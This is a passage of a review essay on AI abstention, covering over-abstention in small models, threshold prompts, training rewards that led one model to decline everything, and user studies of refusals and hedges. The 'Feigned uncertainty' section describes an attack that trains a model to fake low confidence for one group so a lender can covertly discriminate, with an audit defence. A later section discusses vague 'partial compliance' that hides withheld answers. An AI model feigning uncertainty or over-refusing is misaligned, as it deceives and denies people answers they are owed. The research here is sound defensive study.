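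To see where abstention arises, Ling and colleagues used a small language model to judge which conclusion each written chain of reasoning supported. By this measure, adding "Unknown" as an answer option barely changed the reasoning. In 40.6% of abstentions, the reasoning supported the right answer, but the tested model still chose "Unknown". The judging model was fairly unreliable, misjudging about a third of the chains even without the "Unknown" option.

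They also tested Olmo-3-7B, an open model that processes text in a sequence of layers. Adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the later layers, and they conclude that the middle layers preserve the right answer until the later ones override it. But the test tracked the probability of "Unknown", not of the right answer, so it is better evidence of when the abstention appears than of whether the right answer was present before it.

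The models were also more likely to abstain on problems they would otherwise have gotten wrong. By subtraction, they were wrong on about 21 problems in a hundred without the extra option and about 6 with it, and their selective risk fell from 21% to about 9%. Abstaining avoided about 15 wrong answers per hundred problems but lost about 20 right ones.

The effect also depends on the type of question. Adding "Unknown" as an answer option to four sets of multiple-choice questions, including medical and science exams, never lowered accuracy by more than 4.2 points. One possible reason is that "true, false or unknown" is a standard format for logic exercises, where "unknown" means the premises don't determine whether the statement is true.

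Ling and colleagues trace the problem mostly to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the training examples, declining a question that has no answer looks the same as declining one that is too hard, so the model may never learn the difference. Among the Gemma 4 models, tuning greatly increased abstention in the two smallest but had little effect on the two largest, so the problem may be less severe in the leading models.

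### Following a threshold or following the wording

If adding an option can trigger abstentions, a stated scoring rule might also trigger them, even if the model doesn't apply the rule. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this on four small open models, each at three stages of training. Moon prompted the models to abstain if their probability of being right was below a stated threshold, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed.

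At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, although a higher threshold should have increased it. Even without any scoring rule, adding the line increased abstention from 4% to 54%.

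A model whose confidence in an answer is fixed contradicts itself if it declines to give the answer at a threshold of 50% but gives it at 90%. Without the added line, the models made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version made them on 40%. To test whether the models lacked a usable estimate of their own confidence, Moon showed each one its own answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it under the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

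Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. But abstention also changed by at most 3.4 points in four other open models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line. The leading models of 2025 did better. Moon notes that all four in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored below a model that always abstained.

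The small models' abstentions were somewhat informative. With the added line and a 75% threshold, the models answered only 9% of the questions but got 84% of those right. When they had to answer every question, they got 35% to 61% right. As with the logic problems, uncertainty seems to influence which questions a model declines, while the wording of the prompt largely determines how many it declines.

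A deployer can set the number more directly by applying the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct, used marked questions to convert the response into a probability, and withheld answers below the threshold. With this method, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when the marked questions came from one collection and the test questions came from another with more obscure facts, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than adding the line did.

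A prompt can also improve a model's choice of which questions to decline. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) required models to guess after each abstention, which revealed the answers they had withheld. The score was the share of a model's wrong answers that it withheld minus the share of its right answers that it withheld. A perfect policy scores 1, and one that abstains at random scores 0.

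Telling Llama-3-8B to say "I don't know" when uncertain made it decline 99.8% of questions, for a score of 0.006. With a longer prompt that included a request to state its confidence, the points for each outcome and principles such as truthfulness, it withheld 69% of its wrong answers and about 20% of its right ones, for a score of 0.49. For GPT-5 mini, though, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence did slightly better than the long prompt.

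### Detecting missing evidence and answering anyway

Abstention Inflation makes models decline too often, but a model can also detect that evidence is missing and still answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) studied this with 1,404 pairs of tasks based on simulated physics videos. In half of the pairs, one video shows everything needed to determine the outcome, while the other video hides the crucial moment behind a wall or stops too early. The remaining pairs use the same video twice, once with a question that has no answer, such as one about a ball of a colour that never appears.

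The score multiplies accuracy on answerable tasks by the difference between the abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable tasks. A model that always or never abstains scores 0. With a prompt that didn't mention abstention, the best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292. It abstained on 49% of the unanswerable tasks and 1.5% of the answerable ones. GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning, abstained on only 10% of the unanswerable tasks.

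When the prompt told GPT-5 to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, its abstention rate on unanswerable tasks rose to 57%, while its rate on answerable tasks rose only from 0.6% to 1.4%. The model became better at distinguishing the two kinds of task, which suggests that it could already detect many of the gaps in the evidence. The same instruction made a smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, more cautious in general. Its abstention rate rose from 43% to 76% on unanswerable tasks, but also from 3% to 26% on answerable ones.

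Pramono and colleagues then looked for the missing doubt inside three open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to separate answerable from unanswerable tasks of one kind, and tested it on another kind. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe ranked a random unanswerable task above a random answerable one between 57% and 91% of the time, depending on the kinds of task, where chance is 50%. It worked about as well on tasks where the model had shown no doubt in its answer. (They picked the best layer for each test after seeing the results, which makes these figures somewhat flattering.)

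A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its answers, so they also changed the internal activity directly, as Itai and colleagues had done. They took the average difference in Qwen3-VL-8B's activity between unanswerable and answerable tasks and added it to the model's activity. With a prompt that invited abstention, this raised abstention on answerable tasks from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the difference lowered abstention on unanswerable tasks from 67% to 32%.

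With the ordinary prompt, adding the difference had almost no effect, raising abstention on answerable tasks from 0% to 1%. In this model, the prompt seems to control whether the internal signal can influence the reply. In LLaVA-Video-7B, however, the same change raised abstention from 13% to 50% without any invitation to abstain. The signal may also be narrower than general doubt, because in Qwen3-VL-8B, differences measured on videos that stopped too early had little effect on other kinds of tasks.

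### Training with three rewards

Developers can also try to connect uncertainty to abstention during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual scoring gives no points for abstaining, so it encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do. The same remedy works for both, which is to give some credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention c, the model scores best on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above c.

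Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models this way on questions from medical entrance exams. They gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and various amounts for "I don't know". In one variant, they first trained the models on examples with a random 30% of the correct answers replaced by "I don't know". The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

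| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, before training | 67.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B, three rewards (0.3 for abstaining) | 48.0% | 10.3% | 18% |
| Qwen-3-4B, random examples first | 51.0% | 28.0% | 35% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, before training | 46.8% | 53.2% | 53% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, three rewards (0.3 for abstaining) | 0% | 0% | no answers |
| Granite-3.3-2B, random examples first | 39.0% | 40.0% | 51% |

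Three-reward training made Qwen better at choosing which questions to answer. It gave about 20 fewer right answers and about 22 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, and its remaining answers became much more reliable. The versions that started with random examples mostly just abstained more, since their selective risk (the error rate on the questions they answered) hardly changed. This is consistent with their training, because the random examples taught them to abstain regardless of what they knew. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

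Granite learned to decline everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose a model solves 20% of its training problems and receives a reward of 0.4 for abstaining. Abstaining then earns a higher average reward than trying, so training makes the model abstain more often on every problem, including those it could solve. Once the model abstains almost every time, its sampled replies contain too few successful attempts for training to reverse the trend.

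Their method, GracefulRL, changes what training maximizes for each problem. If R is the model's chance of giving a right answer and W its chance of giving a wrong one, the quantity is

(1 − c) log R + c log(1 − W).

The logarithm of R falls without limit as R approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to find right answers even when it mostly abstains. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five instructions, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses, and gave each instruction its own value of c. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

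This is strong evidence of better discrimination, because abstaining at random would have removed right and wrong answers in the same proportion. But the model could solve at most 21% of the problems, so at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. Under the most cautious instruction, c was 0.8, so the model should have answered only when it was at least 80% sure. It was probably overconfident on a test harder than its training problems.

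Arora and colleagues also report that the training carried over to AbstentionBench. The model's F1 score, which combines recall with precision, rose from 0.472 under a mildly cautious instruction to 0.677 under the most cautious one. More frequent abstention alone could explain this increase. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that declined every question would score 0.667.

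In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave different rewards for answerable and unanswerable questions. A model lost a point for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question. On an unanswerable one, it earned 0.3 for abstaining and the full point only if it also identified what was missing. This rewards a response closer to what the man with epilepsy needed than a bare "I don't know".

After initial training on worked examples and then this scheme, a 3-billion-parameter model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of them. It wrongly declined 20.4% of answerable questions, up from 18.8%, so most of the gain came from better distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. On a separate test not used in training, the gain was much smaller, from 30.0% to 40.1%.

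Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2% when the model learned to abstain, but it reached 67.5% when Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of the training. Learning to abstain therefore left the model with about ten fewer right answers per hundred than it could have learned to give.

Some improvements credited to abstention training may also have little to do with abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, examined TruthRL, a training method that scores a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They compared it with using the unchanged model and withholding its least confident answers until both approaches answered the same share of questions.

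Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. For the simpler approach, an external filter, this share was 59.5% with a crude measure of confidence and 84.6% with a better one, based on how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. So TruthRL was no better than a good external filter at choosing what to decline. Its selective risk was still lower because the training had also taught the model to answer more questions correctly.

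Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe of the models' internal activity to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, these models' selective risk (the error rate among the questions they answered) was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, though TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. The deployer can also change the threshold for withholding answers without retraining the model.

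Abstention learned in training can depend on irrelevant wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, and at 75% it answered only 1% of questions. When he put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same request for brevity made it answer nearly all of them. Brevity doesn't affect whether an answer is right, so a deployer who added such a line for style could unknowingly stop the model from abstaining.

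### Feigned uncertainty

An operator could also deliberately make a model abstain when it isn't uncertain. Suppose a lender's model approves or rejects loan applications and sends uncertain cases to a slow manual review. If the lender wanted to avoid customers from one district, it could make the model appear uncertain about them. Those applicants would hear only that the system couldn't decide, which sounds cautious and is hard to challenge. Baier worried about this kind of concealed use of discretion.

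In 2025, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues showed in *Confidential Guardian* that such an attack is practical. Their training method, Mirage, lowers a model's confidence for a chosen group but keeps the right answer as its top choice. Overall accuracy stays high, so an accuracy test would not reveal the attack. The attack is visible in the model's calibration, because the model is right much more often for the targeted group than its confidence implies.

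The proposed defence uses that trace. The lender first commits to one model cryptographically, so that it can't swap in another for the audit. An auditor then supplies a set of cases with known outcomes. The lender runs the model on them and provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the results without revealing how the model works. If the model's accuracy is far above its confidence in some range of cases, the auditor has grounds to suspect that someone has deliberately lowered the confidence.

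The check works only if the auditor's cases include enough people like those in the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. It also can't establish intent. A model may be underconfident by accident, so the auditor has to allow some gap, and a careful operator could keep deliberate underconfidence within it. The lender must also prove that it uses the committed model for real applicants, not only during the audit.

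Rabanser and colleagues designed the method for models that choose from a fixed set of outcomes and attach a confidence score to each. A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure" may provide no such score, and proofs of this kind take a lot of computation for large language models. Even a perfect check would miss a lender that left the district out of its training data. The model would then be truly uncertain about applicants from the district and could be well calibrated, but those applicants would still end up in the slow queue.

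## Experiments on how users judge systems that decline

Even if a system abstains only when it is uncertain, the argument from trust also requires that users notice the abstentions, think better of the answers the system does give, and rely on it accordingly. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people to rate replies for satisfaction, accuracy and trust. These ratings don't show what people would do with an answer, but they matter in practice because developers train models on people's preferences between replies.

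### True answers, false answers and abstentions

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee et al., 2026) reports a February 2026 experiment in which 599 adults in the United States each saw 18 questions with replies. The questions came from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions that Şenol also used, and concerned everyday matters such as whether tap water is safe to drink. Each reply was a true answer, a false answer or an abstention such as "I'm unable to answer that question." The researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare the true and false answers. For the question of whether American lawyers can lie for their clients, the true answer was that strict ethical rules forbid it, and the false one was that lawyers may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

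One group of participants saw no abstentions, two groups saw two abstentions each, and two groups saw four each. In one of the two-abstention groups and one of the four-abstention groups, the AI explained each abstention by saying that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining replies were true and half were false, and participants didn't know in advance that any were false. They rated their satisfaction with each reply and the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

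| Abstentions in 18 replies | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: abstentions | Rated accuracy: true answers | Rated accuracy: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| 2, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| 2, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| 4, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
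| 4, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

In every group that saw true answers, false answers and abstentions, people liked true answers best and abstentions least. They liked false answers much better than abstentions, even though they rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones.

The false answers scored about 3.1 for accuracy, slightly above the middle of the scale, so many participants must have believed them or been unsure. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to be dissatisfied with it, so the satisfaction ratings don't show that people want answers they know to be false. Nahar and colleagues argue that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy, which seems right, but we can't tell from the averages how a participant who recognized an answer as false would have compared it with an abstention.

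The design also put abstentions at a disadvantage. Most of the questions have well-known answers, and a chatbot that can't say whether tap water is safe looks incompetent, whereas one that declines an obscure question about Arctic ice might not. Participants didn't have to act on the answers, so a false one did them no harm. The abstentions offered no partial answer or next step, and participants couldn't rephrase the question, so the experiment tested a bare "I don't know" rather than the longer reply to the man with epilepsy in the earlier example.

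After the session, participants gave an average rating of 4.12 out of 5 to the statement that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information. The researchers label this item as reverse-coded, but the figure makes sense only as plain agreement. People can approve of a policy in general and still dislike it when the system declines to answer their own question, so a survey only about the principle will overstate how well users receive abstentions.

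### Explanations and the frequency of abstention

When abstentions were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, a large gain that still left them rated more than a point below false answers. When participants saw four abstentions, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional abstention more acceptable but can't make up for frequent ones.

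Repetition may be part of the cause. Participants in the four-abstention group saw each of two reasons twice, and a stock phrase is probably less convincing the second time. The researchers also invented the reasons and assigned them to questions by rotation, so participants could read that the AI had found too little information about what happens when you swallow gum. Specific, truthful reasons might stay effective for longer, but the experiment didn't include any.

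The researchers based the abstention rate of 22% (4 in 18) on how often one model declined harmless prompts. GPT-6 Astra abstained far more often on the Arctic questions, so people could react quite differently to the most cautious current behaviour.

An abstention seems to lower users' satisfaction with that reply but not with the others. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 in the group that saw no abstentions and 3.21 in the group that saw two explained ones. Sixteen answers averaging 3.38 and two abstentions averaging 1.91 give an overall average of about 3.21, so the two abstentions account for the whole drop. By the same arithmetic, four unexplained abstentions would lower the average to about 2.9.

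At the end, participants rated the system overall on 13 items, including whether it was competent, trustworthy and useful and whether they would use it again. These overall ratings did not differ significantly between groups. The system that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28), so a modest penalty for abstaining remains possible. Papenmeier and colleagues had earlier found that withholding uncertain predictions did not make classifiers seem less competent or trustworthy. Abstention might therefore have little effect on a company's annual customer survey but greatly lower the ratings it collects on individual replies.

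### People who want definite answers

People also differed in ways the average does not show. Psychologists call a person's desire for definite answers and discomfort with ambiguity the "need for cognitive closure." Nahar and colleagues measured it before the session with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

Among people with a strong need for closure (one standard deviation above the average), the system that never abstained scored 3.64 overall, compared with about 3.23 for the systems that did. Among people with a weak need, it scored lower than the others, at 3.06 compared with about 3.30, although this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the two groups' opposite reactions partly explain why there was no overall effect.

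People were about 1.9 points less satisfied with abstentions than with answers, whether their need for closure was weak or strong. But those with a strong need for closure were worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a weak need for closure. So the people who most favoured a system that always answers were also somewhat more likely to believe its errors.

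A company that adapts its product to each user could lower the confidence threshold for people who dislike uncertainty, which would please them but expose them to more false answers. Nahar and colleagues advise keeping the threshold the same and changing how the system communicates uncertainty, for example with fuller explanations or clearer next steps. They didn't test whether this would satisfy those users.

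### Whether abstaining makes other answers more believable

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that abstentions made people think better of a system's other answers, an effect the trust reason depends on. Participants rated true answers from abstaining systems as no more accurate than true answers from the system that always answered, and the same held for false answers. The groups' average ratings differed by at most 0.12 points. Participants also thought the AI was equally confident in its answers whether or not it sometimes abstained.

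Participants took each abstention as a sign that the AI was unsure about that question, rating its confidence about 46 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale when it abstained than when it answered. But they didn't draw any conclusion about the other questions. Nahar and colleagues write that users "do not automatically recognize caution as discernment".

But the researchers rotated the abstentions across questions, so whether a system abstained was unrelated to whether it would have been wrong. The system that never abstained gave 9 false answers out of 18, those that abstained twice gave 8 out of 16, and those that abstained four times gave 7 out of 14. Coverage fell from 100% to 89% and then to 78%, while selective risk stayed at 50%. Participants who did not place extra trust in the remaining answers therefore judged correctly.

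Nahar and colleagues changed how often the system abstained but held its reliability fixed, so their study can't show whether users fail to notice real selectivity. The test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed varies the reliability instead.

A better test could start from the same 9 true and 9 false answers. One system would decline four questions at random and, on average, be wrong on 7 of the remaining 14. Another would decline four questions it was going to get wrong, leaving 5 errors in 14 answers, or 36%. If people trusted the second system more, they would be responding to a real difference in accuracy. But they might not trust it more, because they wouldn't see the errors it avoided. People who couldn't check the answers would have to notice that fewer seemed implausible, or learn afterwards which ones were right.

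The experiment does show that abstentions alone didn't make people more trusting. This is mildly reassuring, given the worry that users will assume a system that sometimes declines to answer has screened out its bad answers. However, half of the answers were false, and many participants probably recognised a few of them, which would undermine any impression of careful screening. Abstentions might still lead users to trust a system too much if it is wrong only one time in ten and they know little about the subject.

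### Doubt and disclaimers attached to answers

A system can also answer while expressing doubt. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each came with a language model's answer and step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was sound in half of the cases and contained a planted mistake in the other half. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, such as "I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question", or neither.

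| | Sentence of confidence | No such sentence | Sentence of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the answer (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Share who accepted the answer | 96% | 91% | 84% |

Doubt lowered trust, and it did so without regard to quality, since each kind of sentence followed sound and flawed reasoning equally often. The difference between confidence and doubt changed trust in the answer by 0.39 points, while the difference between sound and flawed reasoning changed it by only 0.28. Several participants wrote that statements of uncertainty helped them decide how far to trust the AI. The ratings suggest that they responded to such statements whether or not the statements were informative, so expressions of doubt help users only if the system's doubt tracks its errors. (Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less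 on answers beginning "I'm not sure, but...".)

In this experiment, unlike the one on abstentions, doubt about a single answer also lowered trust in the whole system. This is likely due in part to timing, since Sun and colleagues asked about the system after every question, when the sentence of doubt was still fresh. Each person also saw both confident and doubtful versions. Nahar and colleagues asked once, after 18 replies, and each person saw only one system. Users of a real product presumably form their opinion over many conversations, which is closer to Nahar and colleagues' design but much longer than either experiment.

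A general disclaimer affects users much less than a sentence about a particular answer. In an online experiment in October 2023, 508 people in Germany read a chatbot's account of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first saw a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more.

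More than half of the participants failed a memory check on what they had been told about the chatbot's sources, but excluding them did not change the result. The information was also correct, so readers were not wrong to keep believing it. Still, the result fits the earlier objection to a disclaimer under every reply. An abstention, by contrast, concerns a particular question, and participants in the American experiment understood it that way.

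### The wording of a refusal

Several studies compare ways of declining a request, but they mostly concern requests that a system should not fulfil, rather than those it cannot. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a workshop paper on how models learn to decline, distinguishes the two and criticises existing classifications for often covering only the former. Both kinds of refusal may annoy users, but for different reasons. Someone denied a risky request may feel accused or patronised, while someone whose question a chatbot can't answer may simply think the chatbot is not very good.

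In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) studied requests that a model declines either because it lacks the ability or because of a policy. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of the ways in which models decline, they found that people judged brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than replies that gave information or redirected them. Declining for lack of ability is closer to abstention than declining because of a policy, but it is not the same as declining because of uncertainty, since it may be clear, for example, that a chatbot cannot book a flight.

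The experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, concerned only safety refusals. They asked 480 people to imagine having either a harmless or a harmful motive for a request. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes in order to fill a light-hearted book, or in order to turn them into something offensive. The reply then took one of five forms:

- a full answer
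- a flat refusal ("I can't answer that")
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information on a safer topic
- "partial compliance", a vague and general answer that never mentions that the model is holding anything back.

Participants rated full answers highest, whatever motive they had been assigned, and flat refusals lowest. Partial compliance was by far the best-rated alternative to a full answer, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. Giving a reason and redirecting the user both rated between partial compliance and flat refusal, with reasons doing slightly better. The assigned motives made very little difference to the ratings, but participants were playing a part and may not have kept to it.

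Developers should be careful about applying this result to abstention. Partial compliance pleases people in part because it creates what Zheng and colleagues call "an illusion of compliance". In a safety refusal, a vague reply about jokes may do little harm. But if a chatbot gave the man with epilepsy pleasant generalities about keeping to a routine, he might not realise that it didn't know the answer and had left his question unanswered. That could make him more likely to guess.

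An honest equivalent would give the general information and state what the system can't tell. Wester and colleagues' results suggest that people would prefer this to a bare denial. However, none of these experiments compared it with a confident false answer, the comparison in which abstention did so badly.

### What ratings teach a model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies, a second model (the "reward model") learns to predict which replies they prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer a plausible guess to an honest "I don't know", this training can teach the language model to guess.

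Nahar and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One reply is "State College", which is false, and the other is that the system is not confident enough to answer. A person might suspect that the first reply is wrong and still choose it because it gives a definite answer.

Their ratings give a rough idea of how strong the pressure could be. In the case most favourable to abstention, where it was rare and explained, true answers scored 3.77, false ones 2.99 and abstentions 1.91. If we rescale these scores so that an abstention gets 0 and a true answer gets 1, a false answer gets about 0.58. In the formula for Chow's rule, the penalty for a wrong answer is then about −0.58, which makes it a reward. A system trained to maximise such ratings would do best never to abstain, even on a question it was certain to get wrong.

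This is worse than the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because that grading gives a wrong answer no more points than an abstention. To restore a confidence threshold of 75%, a developer would have to find the errors and subtract about 3.6 points on this scale for each one.

The calculation assumes that satisfaction ratings are used directly as training rewards, which Nahar and colleagues did not test. Their participants rated one reply at a time and never chose between a false answer and an abstention to the same question. They were members of the public who were not told to check facts, whereas a developer can pay raters to look things up. They learned that some answers were false only after giving their ratings, and the researchers did not ask them to rate the answers again. A person who has just discovered that "State College" is wrong might think much better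 of the reply that admitted doubt.

Zheng and colleagues give another reason not to assume that training will reward the replies users rate highly. They gave the five kinds of reply to five widely used reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance below the other forms of refusal, although people liked it best, and several ranked flat refusals highest when the user's motive was harmful. But that result concerns safety refusals, and the models disagreed with one another. Two of them preferred a full answer even to requests that looked harmful. The study doesn't show whether reward models treat an honest "I don't know" better than users do. A developer could test this by having reward models score true answers, false answers and abstentions to the same questions.

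User preferences may plausibly discourage developers from building systems that abstain when uncertain, but this effect has not been measured. In published preference data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies, users do penalize models for declining on ethical grounds. Nahar and colleagues recommend that evaluators separately record whether answers are correct, whether abstentions are appropriate and whether users are satisfied. If satisfaction falls after a model begins to abstain, a developer can use these scores to check whether the model has declined questions it would have answered correctly or has stopped giving false answers that users liked.

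## Experiments on how abstention changes users' decisions

A person may be annoyed when a system declines to answer her question and still make a better decision than she would have made after seeing a wrong answer. Her ratings of the system would reflect the annoyance but not the better decision, so some researchers have compared people's decisions with the correct answers. Their experiments also test an assumption behind the veterinary chatbot calculation, that people judge as well after an abstention as they would with no chatbot at all.

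### Decisions on the questions a system declines

In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people in Britain to sort phrases by whether the writer was shopping for a laptop or a jacket. Software, supposedly from a retailer, suggested labels. Twenty phrases were clear, and the software always labelled them correctly. Another ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", though the researchers knew which product each writer had wanted. For these, the software showed one group of participants the right label, showed another group the wrong label, and abstained for a third.

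| Software's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Ambiguous phrases people got right | Rated performance (1 to 7) | Rated competence (1 to 7) | Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 76% | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| No label | 69% | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong label | 42% | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

People were 27 percentage points less accurate with wrong labels than with no labels. They were 7 points more accurate with correct labels, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. They rated the software about the same whether its labels were right or wrong, probably because they never learned which labels were wrong. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. Of those who saw wrong labels, 56% reported that the labels hadn't influenced them.

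These figures make a stronger case for abstaining than the chatbot arithmetic did. If labels were right 75% of the time and people responded to right and wrong labels as these groups did, their accuracy on the ambiguous phrases would be 0.75 × 76% + 0.25 × 42%, or 67.5%. That is slightly below the 69% for people who saw no label, and the labels would have to be right about 79% of the time to break even. By the chatbot arithmetic, labels that were right 75% of the time should help, because it assumes that people follow whatever answer they get, so a system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. These estimates are rough because the 7-point gain from right labels is uncertain, and people might treat software differently if it were right on some hard phrases and wrong on others.

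In medicine, some mistakes do more harm than others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Banovic and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians' decisions without AI, with an AI, and with an AI that hid predictions likely to do harm. Abstaining partly restored the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw inaccurate predictions. However, when the system notified clinicians that it was abstaining, they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, especially if the clinicians had never used AI in their practice.

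The clinicians may have taken the abstention to mean that the AI had found nothing to treat. Whatever the reason, they did not decide as they would have without AI. A measure of overall accuracy could hide this change. If missing an illness is much worse than treating one that isn't there, a system that abstains could increase the share of correct decisions and still leave patients worse off.

The result may also depend on what people see when a system abstains. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) studied this question using data from wildlife conservation.

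The 2021 study varied the message people saw when the AI passed them a case. They were significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had passed the case on but not what it had predicted. This fits the result with the shopping phrases, since a system that abstains because its prediction is doubtful can still mislead people by showing them that prediction.

A system that abstains on one question can still offer other help. The longer reply to the man with epilepsy gave him useful advice without making a potentially misleading guess about whether he had taken his tablet.

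### Hedged answers

Chatbots often give a guess with a warning attached. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine and some without. When the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The gain in accuracy matters most, because the drop in agreement alone could have come from people doubting every answer.

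The hedge removed only some of the harm, though. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) points out that people with the AI still did worse in this experiment than people without it, even though they were free to consult other sources. They also checked facts less. For those questions and that AI, giving no answer would apparently have served people better than giving a hedged one.

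Small changes of wording can have very large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after each of more than two dozen phrases. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" led to reliance 4% of the time, "I would answer it's" 68% and "I am certain it's" 96%. "I'm pretty sure it's" got 52% and "I'm quite sure it's" got 92%, although many English speakers would struggle to explain the difference. (All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.)

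Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that 84% of people still accepted an answer after reading a sentence that expressed doubt. That sentence came at the end of a chain of reasoning and was about the system's thinking, whereas "maybe it's" qualifies the answer itself. One hedge may work almost like an abstention while another does very little, so developers can't assume that adding hedges will lower reliance by a suitable amount without testing the wording with users.

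### Accepting advice after earlier abstentions

The trust reason also requires that abstaining on some questions change how people treat the AI's answers to other questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had two good options and several poor ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

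The AI gave everyone sound advice on the first two decisions. On two of the next four, it told one group only "No advice available", while the other group got advice on all four. On the last two, it recommended that everyone switch to a good option they hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how often people did.

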